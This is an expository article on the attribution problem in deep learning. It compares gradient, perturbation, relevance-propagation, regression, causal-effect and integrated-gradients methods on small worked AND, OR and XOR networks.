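# The attribution problem in deep learning: what causal effect an input neuron has on an output neuron

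## What the attribution problem asks

The attribution problem in deep learning is to state how much each input of a trained neural network is responsible for a given output. A neural network is a large function built from small ones called neurons, or units. Each neuron takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, the neurons form layers and numbers travel only forward. Input neurons hold the components of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, a blood measurement or one coordinate of the vector that represents a word. Hidden neurons compute intermediate values. Output neurons hold the components of the result, such as a score for each possible label of a picture. Training sets the weights, and once they are fixed, the network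 is an ordinary function f that maps an input x to an output f(x).

The attribution problem is to determine how much each input contributed to a network's output, such as how much one pixel contributed to a score of 0.93. This is harder than computing the output itself. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives practical reasons for solving it. If a network predicts a medical condition from an image, attribution could show the doctor which part of the image led to the prediction, and a developer could use the same information to debug the network. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) defines the problem as finding the causal effect of a particular input neuron on a particular output neuron.

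The word "attribution" also covers two neighbouring problems, attribution to training examples and attribution to internal parts of the network. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that these two problems and attribution to inputs all use much the same techniques. Attribution to inputs keeps the training data and weights fixed and varies only the input.

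Even in this narrow sense, researchers have not agreed on what to measure. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, blame the number of competing methods on the lack of an agreed definition of "attribution". The methods also give different answers. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the inputs identically. Sarpong and Commey attribute much of this disagreement to mathematical choices that users of the methods rarely see.

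### Three small networks

Networks small enough to work out by hand make those choices visible. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each of them 0 or 1, and compute

s = x1 + x2

h = ReLU(s − 1)

where ReLU(z), the rectified linear unit, equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The single hidden neuron h serves three networks, which differ only in the output neuron:

| x1 | x2 | s | h | AND: h | OR: s − h | XOR: s − 2h |
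|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

AND outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, OR when at least one is, and XOR ("exclusive or") when exactly one is. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give almost the same XOR network, but they also pass s through a ReLU, which changes nothing if the inputs are not negative. They note that XOR is important in the field's history because Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a perceptron, an early kind of single unit, cannot compute it. The lecture notes in the University of Notre Dame's *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) build XOR as OR minus AND. This matches the last column of the table, since (s − h) − h = s − 2h.

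Later sections test each definition of attribution on these same three networks, always at the actual input (1, 1). We know exactly what each network computes, so if two definitions give different numbers for the XOR network, the difference can't come from a badly trained model or a lack of data.

### Responsible compared with what?

At (1, 1) the OR network outputs 1. We can't say how much of that output is due to x1 until we specify what x1 would have been otherwise. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make this point about calling any input "responsible" at the outset of *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Sundararajan and colleagues appeal to the fact that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause.

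Every input neuron in a neural network always holds some number, and no value automatically represents absence. Even a pixel of brightness zero is a black pixel, which may well mean something in the picture. Somebody therefore has to choose an input to represent absence, called the baseline. For a network F with n inputs, an actual input x and a baseline x′, Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a vector (a1, …, an) in which ai is the contribution of xi to the prediction F(x). A picture of 100 by 100 pixels with one number per pixel thus gets 10,000 attributions, which software usually displays as a heatmap over the picture. The definition leaves the word "contribution" open, and competing methods define it differently.

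For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black picture as the baseline, and for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's vector. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices: the average input, an example from the training data, a blurred copy of the picture, or a paraphrase of the sentence. The usual advice is to pick a neutral input, but "neutral" can mean different things. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline whose score is close to zero, so that one can read the attributions as parts of the output. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the ideal baseline as a point on the decision boundary, where the network favours neither answer. In a network that outputs the probability of one of two classes, the first baseline scores about 0 and the second about 0.5.

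The baseline can also be an average over many inputs. Janzing and colleagues work mainly with this version, in which the thing to explain is why f(x) differs from the expected output. On the three networks, let the baseline input be (0, 0), and for averages let each input be the result of its own fair coin toss. The baseline input gives 0 in all three networks. The average output over the four equally likely inputs is 1/4 for AND, 3/4 for OR and 1/2 for XOR. The difference to explain at (1, 1) is then:

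| | Actual output | Minus output at (0, 0) | Minus average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

AND and OR look alike against the fixed baseline but quite different against the average one, because an output of 1 is unusual for AND and common for OR. For XOR, whether there is any difference to explain depends on the baseline. I see no fact about the network that makes either column the right one.

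### Setting a value and observing it

Asking what would have happened otherwise is a causal question, and the standard mathematics for it comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model has endogenous variables, which the model explains, and exogenous variables, which stand for everything outside it. Each endogenous variable has a function that computes it from its direct causes and the exogenous variables. All the randomness comes from a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Once their values are fixed, the functions determine everything else.

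The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains interventions using a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob and on whether the gas is connected. The flame equals the gas level if somebody presses the igniter, and the meat, if it is on the grill, cooks according to the flame. With the knob on high and all the other conditions met, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. Suppose somebody instead forces the flame to "low" by outside means, such as kerosene and a match. To represent this, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = low" and keep the other equations. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas level is still high. Replacing the equation in this way is an intervention. Pearl writes it as do(x = a), which means forcing the variable x to the value a while leaving the other mechanisms unchanged.

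If the gas is connected and the igniter is pressed, a cook who sees a low flame can infer that the knob is on low. The cook can infer nothing about the knob after forcing the flame to be low.

The same gap appears in a neural network when its inputs are correlated. Suppose a single coin flip sets both inputs of the AND network, to 1 on heads and 0 on tails, so the data contain only (1, 1) and (0, 0). Whenever x1 is 1 in these data, x2 is also 1, so the average output is E[y | x1 = 1] = 1. If someone instead forces x1 to be 1 regardless of the coin, x2 is still 1 only half of the time, so the average output is E[y | do(x1 = 1)] = 1/2. In the XOR network, forcing x1 to 1 when the coin shows tails produces the input (1, 0) and changes the output from 0 to 1. An observer would miss this effect and conclude that x1 makes no difference, because the network outputs 0 on both inputs in the data.

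Janzing and colleagues represent the general case as several inputs with a hidden common cause. Forcing one input to a value stops the common cause from affecting it, so that input is no longer correlated with the others. The other inputs stay correlated with each other as before.

### The network as a causal model

Chattopadhyay and colleagues apply this machinery by treating the network itself as a structural causal model. The step is short. In a feedforward network each neuron is a function of neurons in the layer before it, and that function can serve directly as the neuron's causal mechanism. The input neurons have no earlier layer, so each becomes a function of background variables, which represent whatever process produced the data. Together with a probability distribution over the background variables, this is a complete structural causal model, and that is the content of their Proposition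 1. For the XOR network it reads

x1 = u1, x2 = u2

h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = x1 + x2 − 2h

with u1 and u2 as the two coins.

Researchers have to defend a causal model of a disease or an economy against rival hypotheses, but a neural network's weights specify all the equations from the inputs onward. Only the distribution of the background variables has to come from data. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the network's architecture. Nearly every input therefore has some effect on nearly every output, and the open question is how large each effect is.

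Questions about inputs and outputs do not require the hidden neurons as separate variables. Corollary 1.1 in Chattopadhyay and colleagues removes them by substitution. Start from the equation of an output neuron, replace each hidden neuron in it by that neuron's own equation, and repeat layer by layer until only input neurons remain. In the XOR network one substitution is enough:

y = x1 + x2 − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

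In the graph, this means deleting the node h and drawing arrows from its parents directly to its children. Any intervention on the inputs gives the same output in the reduced model as in the full network. However, the reduced model has no variable h to intervene on, so it cannot show which route an effect takes.

In the proof of Proposition 1, each input has its own independent background noise variable, which would make the inputs independent of one another. Elsewhere in the paper, a background variable may be a common cause of several inputs, which makes them correlated. The proposition holds in both cases, because its construction does not depend on how the background variables are distributed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do rule out one input causing another. For images, they argue that neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other because one scene produced both, and that painting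 over one pixel does not change the next.

The defence is weaker when inputs influence one another. When a network predicts a sequence and its output at one step becomes its input at the next, earlier inputs influence later ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat that case separately. Inputs can also influence one another in tables of facts about people. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whose high expenses can lead to a negative cashflow, where both are inputs to the lender's network.

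### Effects on the output and effects in the world

That example involves the world behind the data, which makes it easy to confuse a claim about the network with a claim about the world. Janzing and colleagues avoid this by distinguishing the true features of an object from the numbers that go into the algorithm. The two ordinarily coincide, but an intervention in their sense changes the numbers without changing the object.

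A network might, for example, score chest X-rays for a lung disease. The disease causes a shadow on the film, and the shadow's pixels cause a high score. Brightening those pixels in the file may lower the score, but it has no effect on the patient. We can work out effects on the score knowing only that the inputs cause the output, which is true by construction. Working out effects on the patient requires a causal model of lungs and X-rays, which the network does not supply.

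Sarpong and Commey take the stricter view that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions that users rarely state about how the data arose. This seems right to me as a warning about drawing causal conclusions about the world, but it goes too far when applied to the network's own output if the method actually changes an input and records the resulting output. The argument of Janzing and colleagues then applies, regardless of how the true features affect one another.

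Whether a user wants to understand the model or the data depends on the application. A rejected borrower wants to know what affects the output of the lender's model, while a biologist usually wants to learn about the organism and uses the model only as a means to do so. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) examines one case from credit risk and one from biological discovery, and finds that a different way of handling the unfixed inputs works better in each.

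### Three questions that share the word "effect"

Even with the world set aside, "the effect of x1 on the output" can mean three things.

It can mean the individual causal effect, which is the change in the output for one given input when somebody sets one variable to another value. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write it as

y with xi set to α, for input u, minus y for input u as it stands

Here u is the whole input vector, and every component except xi keeps its value. For the three networks at (1, 1), changing x1 from 1 to 0 gives the input (0, 1). AND drops from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. OR stays at 1, an effect of 0. XOR rises from 0 to 1, an effect of +1. These are the effects of removing the 1, so the negative effect in AND means that x1 = 1 was raising the output, and the positive effect in XOR means that it was lowering the output. The two inputs are interchangeable in all three networks,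 so x2 has the same individual effects as x1.

These numbers are beyond dispute, but they belong to one input only. Had x2 been 0, the same change to x1 would have done something else:

| Setting x1 from 1 to 0 | when x2 = 1 | when x2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | −1 |
| XOR | +1 | −1 |

The two entries differ in every row. In the OR row, the individual effects of x1 and x2 at (1, 1) are both zero even though the function depends on both inputs, so relying on the individual effect alone can be misleading. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object to individual effects because interactions between inputs can conceal the importance of any one of them.

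The proposed remedy is to average over a population of inputs. The average causal effect of x1 is the expected output after setting x1 to a value while the other inputs vary as they usually do, minus a baseline. For OR, this recovers the missing influence, since x1 changes the output in the half of cases where x2 is 0. For XOR, the average effect of x1 is zero even though flipping x1 always flips the output, because changes of +1 and −1 are equally likely and cancel.

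The remaining question is what caused the output that actually occurred, for example what made it 1. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classifies "event c caused event e" as a claim about singular, token or actual causation, as opposed to causation at the level of types or populations. The answer is a set of facts, whereas the answer to each of the other two questions is a number. When a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, above the bank's limit of 0.5, Strobel and colleagues look for the smallest sets of the applicant's features that made the score exceed the limit, following a definition by Joseph Halpern and Pearl. One prediction can have several such sets.

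An input's individual effect is not enough to determine whether it is an actual cause of the output. In the OR network at (1, 1), changing either x1 or x2 alone leaves the output at 1, but changing both to 0 makes the output 0.

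## How the question developed, from sensitivity analysis to causal effect

Researchers asked which inputs matter to a neural network long before anyone spoke of an attribution problem, and some of the earliest methods computed the answer directly from the weights. G. David Garson published one in 1991 for networks with a single hidden layer. His method uses the absolute values of all the weights. For each hidden neuron, it divides the weight to the output among the inputs in proportion to their weights into that neuron. It then adds up each input's shares over all the hidden neurons and rescales the totals to sum to 1.

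The three test networks fit this scheme if s passes through its own ReLU. Since x1 and x2 have equal weights everywhere, each gets 1/2 in AND, OR and XOR. The measure depends only on the weights, not on the input values or the biases, so it is the same for every prediction. With a bias of −3 instead of −1, the AND network would output 0 for every binary input, but Garson's measure would still assign each input half of the influence.

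Sensitivity analysis works with the network's function f instead of its weights. An analyst changes one input slightly, holds the others fixed, and divides the change in the output by the change in the input. As the change in the input shrinks, this ratio approaches the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. Averaging the derivatives over a data set gives one ranking of the inputs for the whole network.

### Gradients for a single prediction

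A ranking for the whole network doesn't explain why it gave one particular picture a high score. To explain that score, one can take the derivatives at that picture without averaging them. David Baehrens and colleagues used such derivatives in 2010 to explain individual decisions of Bayesian classifiers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to large image networks to rank the pixels of a given picture by their influence on the score of a given class.

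Their reasoning starts from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular picture I₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score S at I₀. The attribution to a pixel is therefore

|∂S/∂Ii| at I = I₀

Back-propagation, the layer-by-layer application of the chain rule also used to train networks, computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass. For a colour picture, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute derivative among each pixel's three colour channels. The resulting picture is called a saliency map.

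At (1, 1) in the test networks, s is 2 and the hidden neuron is active, so both s and h rise by 1 for each unit added to either input. The gradient with respect to each input is then 1 for AND, 1 − 1 = 0 for OR, and 1 − 2 = −1 for XOR. These gradients equal the drop in output when an input goes from 1 to 0, because all three networks are linear between (0, 1) and (1, 1). The absolute value in the formula discards the sign, so AND and XOR get the same map, although raising an input raises AND's output and lowers XOR's.

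To show that the maps are useful, Simonyan and colleagues used them in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. They took the pixels with the highest gradients as a sample of the object's colours, used a segmentation program to find the rest of the object, and drew a box around the result. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, though their network was trained only on labels, without boxes. This is decent evidence that pixels with large gradients tend to lie on the object, but it is little evidence of which pixels are responsible for the score, since a network may also rely on the background. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf also contributes to the score.

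### Covering part of the picture

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) object that it therefore indicates causes only where a linear function approximates the network well. They add that adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes designed to make a network fail, cast doubt on whether the network's response to such small changes means anything to a person.

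The alternative is to make a large change and run the network again. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, treat this as a separate family of methods, based on perturbation instead of back-propagation, and trace it back at least to a 2008 paper by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. The best-known early version for deep networks is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The attribution to a region R is in effect

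f(x) − f(x with R painted grey)

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" covered parts of photographs with a grey square to test whether a network was recognising the object or just its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the network's answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest pattern in the last convolutional layer was the lettering on the car, but covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct answer most. The output therefore may not depend much on a hidden neuron even when that neuron is strongly active, and only the experiment on the input revealed this.

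Occlusion is a true intervention because it changes the input and records what happens. However, it requires running the network once for every position of the grey square, and someone has to choose the shade of grey. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score for any altered picture may drop simply because the network never saw anything like it in training. Covering one region at a time also misses the effect of inputs that can substitute for one another, so occlusion, like the gradient, assigns 0 to both inputs of the OR network at (1, 1).

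### When the output has stopped rising

The zeros in the OR network are an instance of saturation, which Shrikumar and colleagues reported in 2016. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

For x between 0 and 1, f(x) equals x. Beyond 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and f stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2, the output changes from 0 to 1. Only x could have caused this change, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0. The gradient correctly shows that a small change in x would not affect the output here, but it doesn't explain why the output is 1 rather than 0.

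This is the OR network in another form. If x1 + x2 replaces x, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals s − h for every possible value. Occlusion works for the one-input version, because changing the input from 2 to 0 recovers the whole change in the output. It fails when x is the sum of two inputs and either one alone is enough to keep the output at 1.

One response was to keep the efficient backward pass but change the signal it carries. An early attempt was the deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus, which projects a neuron's activity back onto the picture. Simonyan and colleagues showed that it computes almost the same thing as the gradient, except at the ReLUs, where it blocks any negative signal. In the XOR network, it blocks the signal of −2 that should pass back through h and leaves only the +1 through s, so each input receives +1 instead of the gradient of −1.

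Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, sends the score itself back through the network. Each neuron divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each added to its sum. Relevance is meant to be conserved, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer back to the inputs. Biases complicate this because they also add to the sum. In the OR network at (1, 1), the output of 1 is s − h = 2 − 1, so s receives a relevance of 2 and h receives −1. If the relevance of h is divided between x1 and x2 only, each input ends with 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. If the bias is included, each input ends with 1 − 1 = 0 and the bias receives the entire output.

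DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues (2016 and 2017), compares two runs of the network, one on the actual input and one on a baseline. In place of each derivative it uses the ratio of the two differences:

(change in the neuron's output) / (change in the neuron's input)

It then multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers as if they were derivatives. In the saturation example, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2. Since x changed by 2, its contribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the whole change in the output. The ratio is measured over the whole change in input, so it stays nonzero even where the function is flat and the gradient is zero.

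The remedy has a cost, which Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate with two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two give the same output for every input. Both go from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at (3, 1), but DeepLIFT's ratios give x1 and x2 the values 1.5 and −0.5 in f, and 2 and −1 in g. According to the paper, this happens because ratios of finite differences do not obey the chain rule. They do obey it in a simple chain of neurons, where the middle terms cancel, but the rule can fail when a neuron combines several inputs, as in this pair. A causal effect of inputs on outputs can't depend on how the function is wired, so at most one of these answers can be such an effect. Sundararajan and colleagues avoided the problem with integrated gradients, which adds up true derivatives along a line from the baseline to the input.

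### Fitting a simple model nearby

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by switching groups of pixels on or off at random, and records the network's output for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to these results, with copies closer to the original having more influence on the fit. The coefficients of that sum are the attributions.

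Suppose LIME switches each input of the OR network on or off with equal probability and gives all four combinations equal weight. The best-fitting coefficient for x1 is the average output with x1 on minus the average with x1 off, which is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The next table gives the attribution to x1 at (1, 1) under several of these rules; x2 receives the same attribution as x1 under each rule.

| | AND | OR | XOR |
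|---|---|---|---|
| Garson's measure | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Occlusion with 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| DeepLIFT, baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

LIME's answer depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. If each input switched off divides a copy's weight by nine, the coefficient for OR drops from 1/2 to 1/10, and it approaches 0, the value of the gradient, as the weights fall more steeply. This bears out Sundararajan and colleagues' warning that the neighbourhood LIME explores may lie entirely within the flat region.

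Chattopadhyay and colleagues object instead that regression "primarily maps correlations rather than causation". This is a fair objection to a regression on observed data, where inputs vary together, but it is much weaker against LIME, which sets the inputs itself. When LIME switches the inputs independently and at random, it runs a randomised experiment on the network, and the 1/2 that the regression gives for OR is exactly the difference between the average outputs under do(x1 = 1) and do(x1 = 0).

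### From contribution to causal effect

By 2017 there were several ways to compute an attribution but no agreement on what quantity they should compute. Sundararajan and colleagues asked for each input's contribution relative to a baseline, but did not define "contribution". They could not find an experiment to determine whether a wrong-looking heatmap was caused by the network, the attribution method or the unnatural pictures used for testing. So they chose a method by axioms, which are general requirements that any attribution should meet.

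Chattopadhyay and colleagues presented an early version of their approach on a 2018 poster, where they worded the question in two ways. They asked what happens to an output value when an external agent, the user, changes one of the input features. They also asked what causal effect an input neuron has on an output neuron, which they called the more general question. In their 2019 paper, they kept only the general wording and said it is known in the literature as the attribution problem, citing Sundararajan and colleagues. They also credited Sundararajan and colleagues with defining attributions as the effect of an input feature on the output, but the formal definition Sundararajan and colleagues gave uses "contribution", which doesn't mean the same thing as "effect".

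The causal question adds an experiment that sets the input neuron to a chosen value and averages the output over the other inputs. This defines the effect before anyone proposes a way to compute it, so a method can compute it incorrectly. The experiment also gives a result for every value of the input neuron, which shows how the average output depends on that neuron across its whole range, not just for one image.

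But the reworded question is no longer about a single prediction. The AND network outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (1, 0). In both cases x1 is 1, and with x2 as a fair coin the average output under do(x1 = 1) is 1/2. The causal effect of x1 is therefore the same in both, even though x1 = 1 was necessary for the first output and made no difference to the second. The user's question on the poster, which was about one output value, would have had different answers in the two cases.

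The attributions of integrated gradients, in the 2017 version, sum to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. Chattopadhyay and colleagues drop this requirement, arguing that they are measuring the causal strength of each input, not approximating the network by a sum. Their method therefore does not show a user what share of a score came from each input.

They argue for the change with examples such as f = x1 × x2 at (5, 1000). The gradient is 1000 for x1 and 5 for x2, which makes x1 look far more important, but they write that "in reality" x2 contributed more. The example shows that the gradient for one input depends on the value of the other, but it doesn't establish which input contributed more. Setting either one to 0 removes the entire output of 5000, so by that comparison the two inputs are equal. The dependence on the other input is correct, since adding 1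 to x1 raises the output by 1000 here and would raise it by only 2 if x2 were 2. It is a fault only if one wants a single number for x1 = 5 that holds for every value of x2.

### How new the causal approach was

Chattopadhyay and colleagues say their work is, to the best of their knowledge, the first causal approach to attribution in neural networks, though they acknowledge that others had already modelled networks as causal graphs. They say in the poster that existing attribution methods "are not really causal in nature", but in the paper they treat gradients and perturbations as special cases of the individual causal effect. They show that a derivative is the effect of a tiny intervention divided by the size of that intervention. By that account, Simonyan and colleagues were already measuring a causal effect in 2013, though a very local one.

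The paper identifies *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017) as the most closely related work, but sets it aside as a generalisation of LIME that learns only correlations. The paper does not cite two other works that are closer to its own definition.

In 2016 Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, asked how to measure the influence of inputs on an algorithm's decisions. Their example is a moving company that uses a classifier to choose whom to hire. Its inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated, so a correlation between gender and hiring can't show which of them the classifier uses. The classifier approves 20% of women. When an analyst replaces each woman's gender with a random value, the approval rate stays the same.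 Randomizing lifting ability instead raises the rate by 20%, so lifting ability has more influence.

The general definition takes any quantity of interest Q, such as the approval rate for women, and compares its value on the real inputs with its value after an intervention on input i:

influence of i = Q(X) − Q(X with input i redrawn)

Input i is redrawn from its overall distribution, independently of everything else, while the other inputs keep their values. For a single decision, Q is the output for the person concerned. On the test networks at (1, 1), if x1 is redrawn by a fair coin flip, its influence is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for AND, 1 − 1 = 0 for OR and 0 − 1/2 = −1/2 for XOR. This individual version averages over the input under study and holds the others fixed, whereas Chattopadhyay and colleagues do the reverse.

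Datta and colleagues also ran into the problem of the OR network. They computed each input's individual influence for 19,537 people in a standard data set for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of these people, every input had an influence of 0. They therefore extended the definition to sets of inputs, redrawing all the inputs in a set together. They then used the Shapley value, an averaging rule from game theory, to turn the influences of sets into a number for each input.

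Their framework is general enough to contain the later definition almost exactly. It allows interventions that set the input to a constant α, and Q can be the average output over the whole population. If the inputs do not cause one another, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume, the influence is then

E[y] − E[y | do(xi = α)]

With the sign reversed, this is the average causal effect, with the ordinary average output as the baseline. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a different baseline, which shifts all the values for one input by the same amount. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that Datta and colleagues were not studying deep networks. Still, the definition Datta and colleagues give requires only choosing inputs and observing outputs, which is as possible with a neural network as with any other classifier.

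Harradon and colleagues studied deep networks and used Pearl's do() explicitly. They argue that explanations "must be causal models", because someone asking for an explanation wants to know which changes to the input would change the output. They accept that the network's neurons already form a causal model, but consider it useless to people, who want explanations in terms of things like heads and feet. Individual neurons also have no special standing, since inserting two layers whose weights undo each other gives the network new neurons without changing its output.

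So they trained autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, on the activations at three or four depths of an image classifier. The training rewarded compressed versions that looked like smooth, separate patterns and left the classifier's answer intact. Each pattern served as a concept. To learn the effects, they switched off each concept at random with probability 0.1, recorded what changed in later layers and in the output, and fitted a causal graph to the results. The effect of setting a concept C to c on an output y, given the other evidence Z, is

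P(y | do(C = c), Z) − P(y | Z)

and the expected causal effect averages this over the values of C. In a pedestrian detector, a concept that seemed to pick out a person's outline had an expected effect of 0.097 on the output, while one that seemed to pick out feet had less than 0.001. The figures are rougher than their decimals suggest. The only intervention was switching a concept off entirely, the fitted graph reduced each concept to two levels, and people supplied the names by looking at similar pictures.

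Chattopadhyay and colleagues' claim to be first is too broad. Datta and colleagues had already defined influence by intervening on inputs, and Harradon and colleagues had already applied do() to a deep network, though their experiments intervened on concepts inside the network rather than on its input neurons. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' contribution was to use the network's own equations as the causal model, without fitting a separate graph, and to compute each input neuron's average effect without running the network on the whole data set for every value of that neuron.

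## Dividing an output difference among the inputs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues dropped the requirement that attributions add up to a fixed total, but other methods start from it. These methods divide the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, f(x) − f(x′), among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this requirement clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, such as an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label.

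There are endless ways to divide a total, so authors narrow the choice with axioms.

### The axioms

| Axiom | Requirement | A method that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one component only, and their outputs differ, that component gets a nonzero attribution | The gradient, where the output has stopped rising |
| Dummy | An input that never affects the output gets 0 | Garson's measure, if an input's weights cancel out |
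| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Linearity | The attributions for a·f + b·g are a times those for f plus b times those for g | The absolute gradient |
| Completeness | The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′) | Occlusion |
| Symmetry | If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and they have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they get equal attributions | Switching the inputs from baseline to actual value in one fixed order |

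Deconvolutional networks also break sensitivity, as does guided back-propagation, a variant of the gradient that also blocks negative signals. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)). With x1 held at 3, raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. The signal sent back to x2 is negative, so both methods block it and give x2 an attribution of 0.

The argument for implementation invariance is that training can produce different weights for the same function, depending on how it started. Janzing and colleagues observe that the axiom is pointless if one defines attributions for functions to begin with. It excludes only methods that use the network's internals.

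In the test networks, XOR is OR minus AND, so linearity requires the attributions for XOR to equal those for OR minus those for AND. Absolute gradients fail this requirement at (1, 1), where they are 0 for OR and 1 for AND, so the value for XOR should be −1, but it is 1. Occlusion satisfies linearity but not completeness. Its attributions for AND, OR and XOR sum to 2, 0 and −2, while the outputs differ from those at the baseline (0, 0) by 1, 1 and 0.

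Any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry must give each input half of the output difference on these networks, because the two inputs are interchangeable and both go from 0 to 1. Every such method therefore gives each input 1/2 for AND and OR, and 0 for XOR, so agreement between two of them here is no evidence for either.

### Integrated gradients

With a single input, calculus already accounts for the whole difference, since the derivative added up from x′ to x equals f(x) − f(x′). Integrated gradients extends this to many inputs by moving all of them from baseline to actual value at the same time, along the straight line

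γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′), with t going from 0 to 1

In a small step dt, input i changes by (xi − xi′) dt, and the output changes by approximately

Σi ∂f/∂xi(γ(t)) · (xi − xi′) dt

Each term in this sum belongs to one input. Adding up the terms of input i along the whole line gives its attribution:

IGi = (xi − xi′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi(γ(t)) dt

In words, this is the distance the input moved multiplied by the average gradient along the path. We can prove completeness by adding the attributions of all the inputs. By the chain rule, the sum inside the integral is the derivative of f(γ(t)) with respect to t. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of that derivative is f(γ(1)) − f(γ(0)), which is f(x) − f(x′).

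On the test networks the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is (t, t), so s = 2t and the hidden neuron switches on at t = 1/2. Both inputs have the same gradients:

| | Gradient before t = 1/2 | Gradient after t = 1/2 | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The gradient at (1, 1) reflects only the second half of the line, so it is 0 for OR. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both of the equivalent networks on which DeepLIFT gave different answers, because it uses only the derivatives of the function.

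The proof needs some care at the corners of the ReLU, where no derivative exists. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that it is not enough to assume, as Sundararajan and colleagues did, that the function is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its derivative is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions of limited steepness, which include common deep networks, provided that the line does not run along a corner.

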